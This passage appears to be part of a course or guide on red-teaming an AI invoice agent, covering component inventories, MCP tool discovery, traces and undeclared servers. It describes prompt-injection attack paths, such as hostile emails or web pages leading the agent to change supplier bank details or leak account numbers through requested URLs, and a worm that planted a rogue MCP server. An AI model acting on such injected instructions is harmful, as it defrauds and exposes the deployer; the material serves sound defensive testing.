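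For agents, the OWASP MCP Top 10, still in beta, includes "Shadow MCP Servers", which are unapproved or unsupervised servers that run outside the organisation's formal security governance. In an invented scenario in Microsoft's *MCP09*, a data science team sets up a server for a conference demonstration with the password `conference123` and forgets about it. Three months later an outsider finds it, along with credentials for internal databases. The OWASP entry covers such servers but doesn't cover a missing inventory. A company without an inventory may have no shadow servers, so testers who receive none have a reason to search for these servers but have not yet found one.

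Inventories are basic in the main control frameworks. Inventories of devices and of software are the first two of the 18 controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit. Under the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, organisations should maintain inventories of hardware, software and services, including those from suppliers. An auditor working from either could record a missing inventory as a failed control without attacking anything. NIST is adapting its framework to AI, but that version isn't final, so testers shouldn't cite it as a settled requirement. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. Its status on NIST's project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, is "Reviewing Comments".

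These precedents reasonably support reporting a missing inventory, but give less support for rating it as high severity. OWASP, CIS and NIST treat an inventory as part of security, while MITRE treats poor documentation as a cause of other problems.

### Objections and replies

**A company can know what its agent contains without having an AI bill of materials.** The invoice company may keep its agent's settings in a configuration file that names the model, the MCP servers and the tools. An engineer could turn that file into a list in a morning. Reporting "no AI bill of materials" would then penalise the company for not keeping the information in a particular format.

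This objection succeeds against the course's version of the argument. It is stronger because there is still no broadly accepted set of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026) note in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. As a first step, they propose requiring producers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it, whatever records they use. Their model is the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components but doesn't prescribe the inventory's form.

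A company that merely says it could answer can't rely on this objection. Friedman and Leiserson worry that a company has too little reason to collect the information if the requirement is vague and backed only by the company's own assurance. A tester can avoid the problem by asking for the answer and timing the response. Configuration files also have limits. The invoice agent's file would show that the agent connects to the accounts server, but probably not whether the provider enforces the £500 cap.

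**A missing inventory is a governance gap, not an exploitable flaw.** A company that pays for ten days of red-team testing may be annoyed by a finding that it should keep better records, especially since a consultant could write that about almost any client without touching the system. In *API9:2023 Improper Inventory Management*, the security company Wallarm calls the API version of the problem "less of a technical vulnerability than a process problem that leads to technical failures".

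One argument for treating a missing inventory as a finding is that red-team reports already contain more than working exploits. OWASP asks for reports to list gaps in coverage, and a missing inventory often causes one. Testers can also state how much time it took up. If they spend a day and a half of a ten-day test establishing what the agent contains, the client has lost 15% of the testing time.

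Still, the objection holds for severity. Nobody has shown an attacker gaining anything from the missing inventory, so the finding should be rated lower than a demonstrated theft of bank details. A team should also count it as one finding, rather than separate findings for the model, the tools and the data stores.

**The vendor may be withholding the information.** Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest model developers treat training data and model lineage as trade secrets. They recommend that the deployer record such gaps as known unknowns. That record is enough for most red-team work. The invoice agent's testers, for example, need to know its tools and permissions far more than its model's training data, and the company connected those tools itself.

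A missing inventory is harder to reconstruct if the company bought the whole agent as a service. The vendor may refuse to name the tools, the outside services or even the model, and the company can't discover them on its own. Asking narrower questions can help. A vendor that won't release its component list might still confirm in writing that the agent never included LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. US regulators accepted a similar compromise for connected vehicles. They had proposed that companies file a bill of materials each year. According to Morgan Lewis, after complaints that the information was sensitive, they instead required companies to keep supporting documents, which can include a bill of materials, and supply them on request.

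If the vendor refuses even that, the risk is real, but the deployer's record-keeping isn't at fault. The report should mark the inventory as "withheld by the vendor", and the remedy should be a contract change or tighter limits on what the agent can reach.

In a black-box test, the rules of engagement call for the company to withhold information about the system, so testers would be wrong to report a missing inventory as a failure.

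The company can avoid this by giving the list to someone other than the attackers. Before the test starts, the named contact can request the inventory from the agent's owners, note the time and keep the reply sealed until the attacks are over. If nobody arranged this, the objection still applies and the testers should leave the finding out, because they know only that they didn't receive a list.

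### What the law requires in late 2026

A missing AI bill of materials would currently rarely be a legal breach. The G7 elements are voluntary. The EU AI Act doesn't require an AI bill of materials either, although some of its documentation duties overlap with one. Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV require providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation and give deployers certain information. Annex IV covers the system's architecture, software components, training data and testing, among other things.

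Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery. A red team would therefore be wrong to report a breach of these duties in December 2026.

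The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers among its uses. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own staff should get legal advice on whether it counts as the provider as well as the deployer.

Some sectors have stricter rules for ordinary software. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and Morgan Lewis notes that the regulator may refuse to accept an application if its SBOM is deficient. The payment card standard binds many companies through their contracts. The finding should name any such rule that applies to the agent, or rest on the security risk alone if none does.

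### How common the gap is

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks deployers to list an agent's components and then checks the answers. The nearest figure is IBM's finding that only 37% of organisations have a policy to detect shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. Help Net Security quotes it from an OWASP report, and it appears to come from IBM's 2025 study of the cost of data breaches. IBM sponsored the study, and the Ponemon Institute conducted it among 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. IBM sells security products, and breached organisations may have weaker controls than others.

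Even if the 37% figure is accurate, it measures policies on unapproved AI, not inventories of approved agents. An organisation can have such a policy without a list of what its approved agents contain, and a small firm with one agent might know every part of it without having a policy.

The LiteLLM records are more useful because they show what people did rather than what they said in a survey. PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs took the newest version suggests that many users could not have named their exact version from memory or an old list. It doesn't show how many could have looked it up. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to maintain AI bills of materials internally, which is a little evidence in the other direction. With so little data, a red team shouldn't tell a client that it is typical or unusually bad.

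### A timed request with four outcomes

A red team can settle most of these arguments for a particular company by timing the reply to one request. The team asks the deployer to list the agent's models, tools, tool servers, data stores and libraries, along with who operates each one and what each tool and credential permits. The deployer has one working day to answer and may use any source, including configuration files, scripts, colleagues and suppliers.

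The testers then ask the company a question about one component and give it two hours to answer. A good example is whether version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, the compromised releases, ever ran on the agent's machines, including inside another package, and which credentials it could have read. If the company can't answer using its list, the list isn't complete.

| Outcome | What the deployer does | Severity | Remedy |
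|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | Supplies a current list that covers the whole request | None | Update the list whenever the agent changes |
| Answerable by query | Has no list, but gets every answer from configuration, logs or scripts in time | Informational | Save the queries and run them at each release |
| Partial, with stated unknowns | Answers most of the request, marks the rest "unknown" or "withheld", and names who might know | Low, or Medium if nobody knows what a tool or credential can do outside the company | Get the missing answers, or restrict the component until they arrive |
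| Unanswerable | Gives no answer or conflicting answers, and can't say what is missing | Medium, or Low if the agent has no private data and can't act outside the company | Appoint an owner, build the list and add no new tools until it exists |

None of the ratings is above Medium, because the testers haven't yet attacked anything. If they later steal data through an unlisted server, that theft is a separate finding with its own severity, and they can name the missing inventory as a contributing cause.

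A company that can identify the gaps in its inventory is in a much better position than one that can't. If the invoice company says it doesn't know the scope of its mail credential, the testers can check that first. But if two departments send different lists and neither can explain the difference, the testers don't know how much else is missing.

The scale creates a perverse incentive, because a company that confidently sends a wrong list gets a better grade on the first day than one that honestly writes "unknown". The grade should stay provisional until the testers have compared the list with the running agent. They should also record how many people it took to answer, because if only one engineer could do it, the company may lose the answer when that engineer leaves.

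The deadlines and ratings are judgements, and nobody has checked whether two teams would grade the same company alike. A bank with hundreds of agents might reasonably set a shorter deadline, since it should have automated the work. A small firm with a single agent may never need more than answering by query.

### A written-out finding

In this example, the invoice company has no inventory and its staff disagree about what the agent can do.

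| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | The company cannot establish which tools its invoice agent can call |
| Outcome and severity | Unanswerable; Medium |
| Request | The testers emailed the named contact at 09:00 on Monday and asked for a reply by 17:00 |
| Response | At 11:40 a developer sent a list of six tools. At 15:10 the finance systems manager sent a list of seven, including `update_supplier`, which the developer did not recognise. By 17:00 neither could say which list was right, or which credential the agent uses on the accounts server |
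| Evidence | The request, both replies with their times, and notes of a call with both people |
| Risk | If someone stole the agent's credentials, the company could not tell quickly which to replace or what the thief could do with them. If the agent can call `update_supplier`, a hostile email might change a supplier's bank details, and the clerk might then approve a payment to the attacker |
| Limits | The testers have not yet shown that the agent can call `update_supplier`, or that anyone has exploited the gap |
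| Cost to the test | The testers spent one and a half of their ten days establishing the agent's components |
| Remedy | Make one person responsible for the list; export the agent's tools from its configuration at every release; ask the accounts provider in writing what the credential permits; add no tools until this is done |
| Retest | Repeat the request after 30 days, with someone else answering. The company passes if it supplies a complete list or gets every answer by query |

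The finding's title describes what the company can't do and doesn't mention an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). If the title had been "No AIBOM available", the company could have closed the finding by generating a file from the developer's six tools, without learning whether the seventh existed.

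## Rebuilding an inventory from the running system

At the invoice company, a developer listed six tools and the finance systems manager listed seven. The testers can examine the agent to find out which list is right, and doing so also produces most of the missing inventory. OWASP's reconnaissance phase includes some of this work, but here the company's own staff open the files and run the queries.

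Someone with production access collects the inventory while a tester watches, so the testers never need production credentials. Nobody changes the system. The testers record the names of keys and passwords, such as `MAIL_TOKEN`, but never their values. Anyone who will start the engagement without an inventory takes no part in this work.

Sources will disagree, so each entry needs a source, a date and a confidence rating:

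- High: the running system returned it, or a log kept outside the agent recorded it.
- Medium: it appears in configuration, code or a supplier's written statement, or a component reports it about itself.
- Low: only a member of staff or the agent mentioned it.

### Configuration files and code

Files are the quickest place to start. The host's configuration usually names the model, the MCP servers, how to start or reach each one, and the credentials they need. The source code contains any tools a developer wrote directly into the host, along with either the system prompt or the location the host loads it from. A lockfile lists the libraries and the exact versions that a build chose.

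Feldman (2025), in *Not All AI BOMs Are Created Equal*, argues that a repository reveals much more about risk than a list of models and vendors does, because it contains the tool definitions and their limits. Feldman writes for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. One of Feldman's examples is a system prompt containing a refund authorisation token, so testers should search prompts for secrets too.

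Configuration files don't show what a server offers, and they may not match what is running. Someone may have edited the production copy by hand, or the host may read some values only when it starts. An attacker may also have changed the file. Feldman describes two vulnerabilities from 2025 that let attackers modify an MCP configuration after a user had approved it. Staff should therefore copy the file directly from the production machine and record its hash and modification date. Feldman also describes attackers hiding commands as invisible characters in instruction files for coding assistants, so a tester should check the raw characters as well as the visible text.

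### Asking the MCP servers

Since MCP dropped its opening handshake in July 2026, a client can send a server a `server/discover` request at any time. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to support this request. The reply lists the protocol versions the server supports, the kinds of features it offers (such as tools or data resources), usually its name and version, and sometimes written guidance for the model. Testers should copy that guidance into the inventory because the host may pass it to the model.

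The protocol doesn't verify the reported name and version, and under its specification clients should not rely on them for security decisions. A reply of "version 2.3" is therefore weaker evidence than the hash of the installed package.

A second request, `tools/list`, returns each tool's name, description and input format. Long lists come in parts, and a `nextCursor` value in the reply means more tools follow. A tester who overlooks this value will record only the first part. `resources/list` and `prompts/list` list data and prompt templates in the same way.

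The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so the reply can depend on who sends the request. This could explain the disagreement at the invoice company. If the developer's own login can't change supplier records, the accounts server may leave `update_supplier` out of the developer's list and include it in the agent's. Staff should therefore send the request from the host, using the agent's credential.

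Older servers need more care. The Model Context Protocol (2026) says in its list of changes that tool lists no longer vary between connections, so on older versions they could. Some servers support both generations of the protocol. For example, pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes one that accepts both the 2024 handshake and the new independent requests. Testers should use whichever version the agent's client uses.

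The server's list can also differ from the one the model receives. A client that connects over HTTP must discard tools whose definitions break certain header rules, and it may keep using an old saved list. Servers can announce a change, but clients don't always act on it. In *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, users discuss a failure to act on such an announcement during a session, and one says Claude Code has the same problem. These are user reports, not a systematic test, but they are enough reason to check the host's records as well.

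The `resources/list` response may also omit some of the data the agent can reach, because a tool can return a link to a document that never appears in that list. Servers can attach notes about a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a tool marked as read-only still needs a test.

### Execution traces

A trace records the steps that software took to handle one request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording traces, defines standard field names for AI systems. The fields below come from its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

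| Field | Use in an inventory | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model name the host asked for | May be an alias |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model name that came back | Recommended, not required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The provider, as far as the tracing software can tell | May differ from the real provider |
| `server.address` | Where the request went | May be an intermediary |
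| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tools available to the model | Off unless someone turns it on |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The system prompt | Off unless someone turns it on |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | A data store the agent used | An identifier, which staff may have to look up |

Comparing the requested and returned model names can show which version ran. In OpenTelemetry's example, a host requests `gpt-4` and the reply comes from `gpt-4-0613`. A similar pair in the invoice agent's traces would let the testers replace "version unknown" with a version and a date.

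Traces also record individual tool calls under the operation name `execute_tool`, so they show which tools the agent used. To see which tools were available to it, the company can turn on recording of tool definitions in a test copy and send a few requests. OpenTelemetry advises against recording these definitions by default because they can be large. The company should be more careful about recording full messages, which are likely to contain personal data.

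OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as in development. It tells makers of existing tracing software not to switch to newer field names by default. Two parts of the same agent may therefore record the same fact under different names, and testers may have to search for both.

The main weakness of traces is that they record only what happened during tracing. If the agent uses a tool once in every 200 requests, a random sample of 100 traced requests has about a 61% chance of missing it. A tool that runs only at the end of the month won't appear in traces taken mid-month.

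### Network and gateway logs

Network logs record which addresses the host contacted. An address that matches nothing in the configuration is worth investigating because a forgotten tool or library may be using it.

A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers can provide more detail, because the new protocol puts the method and tool name in the HTTP headers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, servers reject any request whose headers don't match its body. A company that logs these headers can therefore list every tool the agent called through the gateway without storing any messages.

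The gateway has no record of servers that the host runs as local programs, because their messages never cross the network. It also misses calls that a tool built into the host makes directly to another service. The invoice agent's mail server is a local program, so the agent's gateway log covers only the accounts server.

### Identity records

Identity records are the best evidence of what an agent could do but hasn't done yet. They include service accounts (accounts created for software), the names of keys, and delegated access grants, which employees or administrators give to let an application act on an account. For the invoice agent, the mail provider's administration page would show whether the grant covers one mailbox or every mailbox in the company, and whether it allows sending. Checking these records is usually the fastest way to fill in the authority column.

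The records may also show that the agent has been granted access to a service that no configuration file mentions. Staff should look up when the agent last used that access, but shouldn't revoke it until the testers have recorded it.

Shared accounts limit what these records can show. If the agent uses the same account as the payroll software, the account's permissions may not reflect what the agent needs, and its login history will mix logins from both. Local tools may need no credential. A command-line shell, for instance, runs with whatever rights the host already has. A permission to create payments also does not show whether the accounts server rejects payments above £500.

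### Interviews and the agent's own account

People know things that no system records, such as the accounts clerk's habit of approving payments in batches on Friday afternoons or a developer's plan to add a tool next week. Testers should interview the developer and the finance systems manager separately and ask them to describe real tasks. Asking "What happens when a new supplier sends its first invoice?" will probably bring up more than asking "Which tools does the agent have?" Interviews will still miss any component that both people have forgotten.

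Testers can also ask the agent which tools it has. The answer is often mostly right, because the host gives the model a description of each tool. But the model may omit a tool or list one that doesn't exist, and its system prompt may include an instruction not to discuss them. The model also doesn't receive a tool's credentials or details of the checks on the tool's server. Its answer is a lead to check in the files and listings, and shouldn't raise any entry above Low.

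### From a configuration file to inventory rows

On Tuesday 1 December, the developer opens the invoice agent's configuration on the production machine. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "large-latest",
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "mail-mcp",
      "args": ["--mailbox", "invoices"],
      "env": {"MAIL_TOKEN": "${MAIL_TOKEN}"}
    },
    "accounts": {
      "url": "https://mcp.accounts.example",
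      "headers": {"Authorization": "${ACCOUNTS_KEY}"}
    }
  }
}
```

The file gives a model alias, two servers and the names of two credentials. The host starts the mail server as a local program, while the accounts server is at an outside address. No tools are listed, so the developer sends `tools/list` to each server with the agent's credentials. The accounts server returns the following, with descriptions and input formats removed here:

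```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "create_payment"},
    {"name": "read_ledger"},
    {"name": "read_supplier"},
    {"name": "update_supplier"}
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

There is no `nextCursor`, so this is the whole list. The `ttlMs` value allows a client to reuse it for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The testers combine the two files with the other sources and write these rows, among others:

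| Entry | Source | Date of evidence | Confidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model called as `large-latest` | Production configuration | 1 Dec | Medium | How often the provider changes the version |
| Model version `large-2026-10` | Returned model name in traces | 27 Nov | Medium | Whether the same version answers today |
| Mail server runs on the host | Configuration; list of running programs | 1 Dec | High | What `MAIL_TOKEN` permits |
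| Mail server is version 2.3 | Reply to `server/discover` | 1 Dec | Medium | Whether the installed package matches |
| Accounts server offers `create_payment` | Tool listing; calls in the gateway log | 1 Dec; 27 Nov | High | Whether the server enforces the £500 cap |
| Accounts server offers `update_supplier` | Tool listing | 1 Dec | High | Whether a call would succeed, and whether anyone must approve it |
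| Host includes `search_contracts` | Source code | 1 Dec | Medium | Who can add contracts to the index |
| Agent has `export_report` | The agent's answer, in one of three attempts | 1 Dec | Low | Whether the tool exists |

The finance systems manager was right. The mail server offers two tools, the accounts server offers four, and the host's code contains one more, `search_contracts`, for a total of seven. When the developer repeats the listing with a personal login, `update_supplier` disappears, which explains the list of six.

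Each rating applies only to the statement in its row. The testers can be confident that the accounts server offers `update_supplier` without knowing whether the server would let the agent use it. If they search the code and listings for `export_report` and find nothing, they should note that in the row rather than delete the row, in case the name turns up again.

### Static and runtime discovery

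Static discovery reads files without running the agent, while runtime discovery observes the agent as it runs. A static scan can find a tool that the agent has never used, but not one that the host loads from an address it receives at startup. Traces and logs can reveal a tool loaded that way, but not one that the agent has never used. MCP listings come from a live server, but they don't show whether the agent has called any of the listed tools.

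Two open-source scanners with confusingly similar names automate much of the static work. AgentBOM (installed as `ai-agentbom`) searches a repository for model names, agent frameworks, prompt files, MCP configurations and the names of credentials. It also looks for sensitive abilities, such as shell commands or database access, and infers which of them the agent could reach. It works offline and does not run the code, so it is safe to use on an untrusted repository.

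These precautions also create gaps. AgentBOM skips files larger than 1 MB and doesn't evaluate configuration assembled at run time. It finds components by matching patterns, and the example models in its documentation, including `gpt-4o` and `claude-3-sonnet`, are old, so testers should check that it recognises current names. For the invoice agent, it would probably find both MCP servers in the configuration but not the four tools on the accounts server.

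agent-bom covers more. It reads the MCP settings of many AI clients, including Claude, Codex and Cursor, as well as packages from 15 ecosystems, and links each agent to its servers, tools, packages and credential names. It can export the result as CycloneDX or SPDX. In the project's sample data, a document agent connects to an MCP server that contains an old version of the image library Pillow with a known vulnerability. The display marks some links as modelled instead of observed, and a path on it doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the flaw.

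According to agent-bom's *AI-BOM coverage map*, users need evidence from a proxy, a gateway, traces or platform logs to document live behaviour. The project supplies a proxy and a gateway, but a company should try them on a test copy first because the agent's traffic passes through them.

### How accurate the tools are

Neither scanner's PyPI page gives the number of components it misses. The agent-bom coverage map lists percentages from 58% for people and process to 85% for software dependencies, but these are the maintainers' own estimates of how complete each part of the software is, not detection rates.

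In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) test a system for a related task. It combines an AI bill of materials with records from the running software to decide whether an attacker could exploit a known vulnerability. They tested it on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic agent systems of 50 to 5,000 components each. Of the vulnerabilities it called exploitable, 96% were (precision), and it caught 92% of the exploitable ones (recall). It produced up to 42% fewer false positives than matching a component list against known vulnerabilities alone. Including AI-specific components changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved them.

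This is decent evidence for combining static and runtime information, at least in controlled conditions. But the system started from declared components, so the recall figure doesn't measure how well it finds undeclared ones. Radanliev and colleagues present the results as evidence of feasibility, not of accuracy in real deployments.

A red team can roughly estimate its scanner's detection rate by planting components in a copy of the repository. It might add one MCP server to a configuration file, write one tool directly into the code, build one server address from two variables, and include one package as a dependency of another. If the scanner finds only the MCP server and the package, the team knows to search by hand for tools written into the code and addresses built from variables. Four components are far too few for a reliable detection rate, but they quickly show what kinds of components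 the scanner can't find.

### Agents that report their own inventory

A more direct approach is to have the agent's software report its components while it runs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had been given the Agent Control Standard. A May 2026 draft of the standard defines two messages for reporting components. The agent's software sends `agbom/snapshot`, a full inventory, at the start of each session, and `agbom/changed` whenever a component changes during the session. A separate program called a Guardian receives both messages and can refuse a session that contains a banned component.

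These messages come from the host's software, so they are better evidence than the agent's own answers about its setup. A tester could collect one snapshot a day to build a dated series of inventories. However, a deployment can follow the standard's mandatory core without sending either message, and one that claims only the basic inventory profile doesn't have to report changes during a session.

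The draft's inventory covers models, MCP servers, other agents, tools, knowledge sources, memory stores and the agent's capabilities. It has no component type for ordinary packages, so it would not have revealed the compromised LiteLLM versions. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, from a related standard, does include packages. The draft also requires a version for every model, which is awkward for a company that calls a model by an alias and doesn't know the version. Tools have a field for their general ability, such as `filesystem.delete`, but the draft lists none for spending limits or approval rules. The released standard may differ, but testers would still need the identity records and interviews to establish the agent's authority.

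### When the model is hidden

Some deployers don't know which model their agent uses, because a vendor chose it or an intermediary passes requests on. The model's identity affects how testers interpret their results. Jung and colleagues found that the same method succeeded about four times as often against one model as against another.

The returned model name and the server address are the easiest clues to which model the agent uses. The provider's name is less reliable because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so tracing software may record `openai` for a model that another company made. An intermediary could also change the model's name before the reply arrives.

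Token counts can help rule out model families. A token is a piece of text that the model processes as one unit, and model families divide text differently. A tester can send two requests that are identical except for one added paragraph, then subtract the reported input counts to cancel out the hidden system prompt. If the difference doesn't match what a suspected family would produce, the model probably belongs to another family. A match is weaker evidence, because several versions often divide text the same way. The method works only if the vendor reports the counts.

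In another method, often called fingerprinting, testers ask the model a set of questions and compare its answers with those of known models. This can only identify models in the comparison set, and a long system prompt or further training can change the answers enough to cause a wrong match. If the vendor says which model it uses, testers can instead send the same prompts many times to the vendor's service and to that model directly, then check whether the answers differ by more than chance. A clear difference may come from a hidden prompt or a different randomness setting rather than a different model. Asking the model for its name is the least reliable method, since models sometimes give the name of another company's model.

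The accuracy measured for any of these methods applies only to the models and settings tested. Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when changes are rare. Suppose a daily test detects 90% of model changes and gives a false alarm on 5% of unchanged days, and the provider changes the model on one day in 50. Over 1,000 days, the test would correctly detect 18 of 20 changes but also give 49 false alarms, so about 73% of its alarms would be false. The company should treat an alarm as a reason to repeat a few attacks, but should not accuse its provider on that basis.

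Testers can't determine from a model's outputs what data went into it or whether the provider will replace it. They can still attack the production service without knowing the model's name.

### Agents that a vendor hosts

When a company buys the whole agent as a service, the vendor has the configuration, code and traces. The company can still examine the connections between the vendor's systems and its own. The access the company has granted sets an upper limit on what the agent can do in the company's systems. If the mail grant allows only reading, the agent can't use it to send mail from the company's mailbox, whatever tools the vendor has built.

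The grant doesn't limit where the vendor's software sends data, such as a contract, after the agent has read it. With the vendor's permission, testers can put a link to a unique web address in a test document and monitor that address for visits. A visit shows that something in the vendor's service opened the link, but not which component did. If there are no visits, testers learn very little about where the document went.

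The inventory will still have gaps, and an entry that says only "unknown" omits what the testers learned while trying to fill them. A more useful entry might read: "Outside services used by the vendor's agent: unknown. The company asked on 30 November and the vendor declined on 2 December. The mail grant allows reading one mailbox and no sending. Ask again when the contract comes up for renewal in March." The next team can then see what limits the risk and won't have to start again.

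Testers should also avoid recording something as absent just because they found no evidence of it. If no trace contains a call to `update_supplier`, the entry should be "not observed in 400 requests between 2 and 27 November" rather than "not used". The same applies to a scan that lacked permission to read part of the company's cloud account. The agent-bom documentation treats that result as partial evidence.

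### The cost of making the list

A company paying for ten days of attacks may object that it gets fewer if the testers spend some of them compiling lists. In the earlier finding, they lost a day and a half. Discovery also adds to the remaining work. `update_supplier` gives an attacker a third harmful action. Combined with two untrusted inputs and three private stores, it creates six more paths, which take 180 more runs at 30 runs each.

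Those six paths probably matter more than some of the original twelve, because they could lead to the payment fraud described in that finding. Testers who started attacking on the first morning with the developer's list would have had more time, but no reason to try those six paths.

The company can save much of the testers' time by exporting the configuration, collecting the access grants and turning on the extra trace fields before the engagement starts. The testers can then limit their own inventory work to about a day, starting with the tool listings and identity records because these show what an attacker could use. Libraries can wait, and a scanner can do most of that work, because Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in components listed in an SBOM can't be exploited in the product. Testers can also leave tracing on during the attacks and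 add what it records to the inventory.

The objection is strongest for short tests. In a two-day engagement, a full day of listing would take half the time, so the team should stop after a few hours, mark the remaining entries as unknown and begin attacking. A company with dozens of agents should have its own engineers compile the inventories as a separate project, because experienced red-teamers are expensive.

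## Comparing the inventory with the running agent

Once the testers have rebuilt a list of components from the running system, they can compare this observed set, R, with the set the company declared, D. Each component is in both sets, only in D, or only in R.

| Group | Meaning | Example in the invoice agent | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R minus D | Undeclared: in the running agent but not on the company's list | A server that fetches web pages | Tell the named contact the same day, find out who added it, rate it and add its paths to the plan |
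| D minus R | Stale or dormant: on the company's list, with no sign of it in the running agent | A tax-reporting tool | Find out whether it is gone or merely idle |
| Both | Declared and observed, though the details may differ | `create_payment` | Compare the version, definition and authority |

If the company has no list, D is empty and every component counts as undeclared, but the missing inventory is still a single finding.

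Both lists need to use the same name for the same thing. The inventory might have a row for "accounts server, version 1.8" while the configuration file has only a web address. A program that compares names would report one undeclared component and one stale entry, although nothing has changed. Matching on addresses, package names and hashes is safer, and a person should check whatever remains unmatched.

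Even a perfect match between the inventory and the running agent covers only the components, not how data moves between them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* needed traces of actual runs to establish that one tool's output had reached another tool.

### Undeclared components

Suppose that in October a developer at the invoice company added an MCP server that fetches web pages, so the agent could look up new suppliers on a public company register. Nobody updated the nine-row inventory, and the testers find the server in the production configuration.

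The server is both a source of untrusted input and a channel for sending data out. Anyone can publish a web page that contains hostile instructions. Whenever the agent requests a page, whoever runs the site receives the full address, so an attacker who runs a site can obtain a supplier's account number by getting the agent to request an address that contains it.

The declared list gave twelve attack paths. With the web server, the count is:

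3 untrusted inputs × 3 private stores × 3 outward actions = 27 paths

A plan based on the declared list therefore covers 12 of 27 paths, or 44%. Of the 15 it misses, three start with a web page and end with a web request, six only start with a web page, and six only end with a web request.

Coverage is worse among the most dangerous paths. Outsiders can write web pages and nobody approves the agent's web requests, so the answers to the ranking questions about inputs and actions are "yes" for the server. The top group grows from two paths to eight, and the declared plan covers two of the eight. These counts leave out `update_supplier`, the other tool missing from the inventory. Counting it as a fourth outward action would bring the total to 36 paths, and the declared plan would cover a third of them.

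It is better to rate an undeclared component by who can influence it, directly or through the model, and by what it can do. *Agent SBOM and Supply Chain Assessment* rates undeclared components by how reachable they are, so it treats an MCP server that the agent contacts on every turn as critical and a rarely used tool as less severe. Frequent contact matters if an attacker controls the server, since everything the server returns can influence the model. But rating by reachability alone would put a clock that the agent uses constantly above a payment tool it uses once a year, even though the payment tool is more dangerous.

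| Who can influence it | Acts or sends data outside without approval | Reads private data, or acts only with approval | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside the company | High | Medium | Low |
| Only staff or known suppliers | Medium | Low | Informational |
| Nobody, as far as the testers can tell | Low | Informational | Informational |

Because the invoice agent reads strangers' emails, every tool its model can call belongs in the top row. The lower rows are for agents that read only internal documents and for unused components, such as a database that no tool uses. If the testers don't know a component's authority, they should assume the worst until they have tested it. The web server is rated High, and so is `update_supplier` until somebody shows that the accounts server would refuse the call or require approval.

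The ratings are judgements made before any attack, so none is above High. The testers should also revise the company's provisional grade for its inventory, since it omitted this server and was therefore incomplete.

### When an attacker adds the component

Many undeclared components are probably forgotten additions like the web server, but an attacker can add one too. In February 2026 the security company Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that spread through npm, the public repository for JavaScript packages. According to SecurityWeek, its packages posed as popular developer utilities, cryptocurrency tools and AI coding tools. The code installed a rogue MCP server aimed at four coding assistants (Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf) and used prompt injection to steal data. It spread further using stolen npm and GitHub credentials. The packages are no longer on npm, but their removal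 doesn't undo changes on machines that have already run them.

Comparing the two lists would reveal such a server only if the attacker's change affected R but not D. The course recommends generating the inventory automatically from the agent's configuration at each build. If the company generates it from a file that the attacker has edited, the rogue server appears in both lists and looks declared. The company should therefore keep the last list that a named person approved and compare each new list with it.

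If nobody at the company recognises an undeclared server, the testers may have found a real attacker, so they should pause the engagement, preserve the configuration and logs, and call whoever handles security incidents.

### Stale and dormant entries

A stale entry describes a component that someone has removed, while a dormant entry describes one that is still available even though the testers saw no sign of it. For example, if the invoice inventory also listed a tax-reporting tool that the host loads only at the end of each quarter, in November that tool would look the same to testers as one the company dropped in the spring.

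One failed connection doesn't show that a server is gone. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing MCP servers, confirmed 464 of them on 21 July and could no longer reach 193 (41.6%) three days later. Some of the 193 may have come back since, because the result would fit servers that start on demand and shut down after use.

The testers should ask the tool's owner and then look for its code and its credential. A credential that still works after the company has removed the tool is a finding, and the company should revoke it. A configuration that still points to an abandoned web address may also be a finding, because someone else may be able to register the address and answer the agent's calls. A dormant tool stays in the test plan. The testers should load it in a test copy, since an attacker might get the agent to use it at a time that suits the attack.

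### When the name matches but the component has changed

For a component on both lists, the testers compare the version, hash, address, description, input format, credential and approval rule. Suppose the inventory gives `create_payment` a £500 limit but the accounts server now allows £5,000. The plan has then ranked the tool's paths too low. A comparison program such as AgentRiskBOM's can detect the difference only after someone has collected the current values from the running agent.

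Some differences are mistakes in the original list. Others are drift, meaning that the agent has changed since the company made the list.

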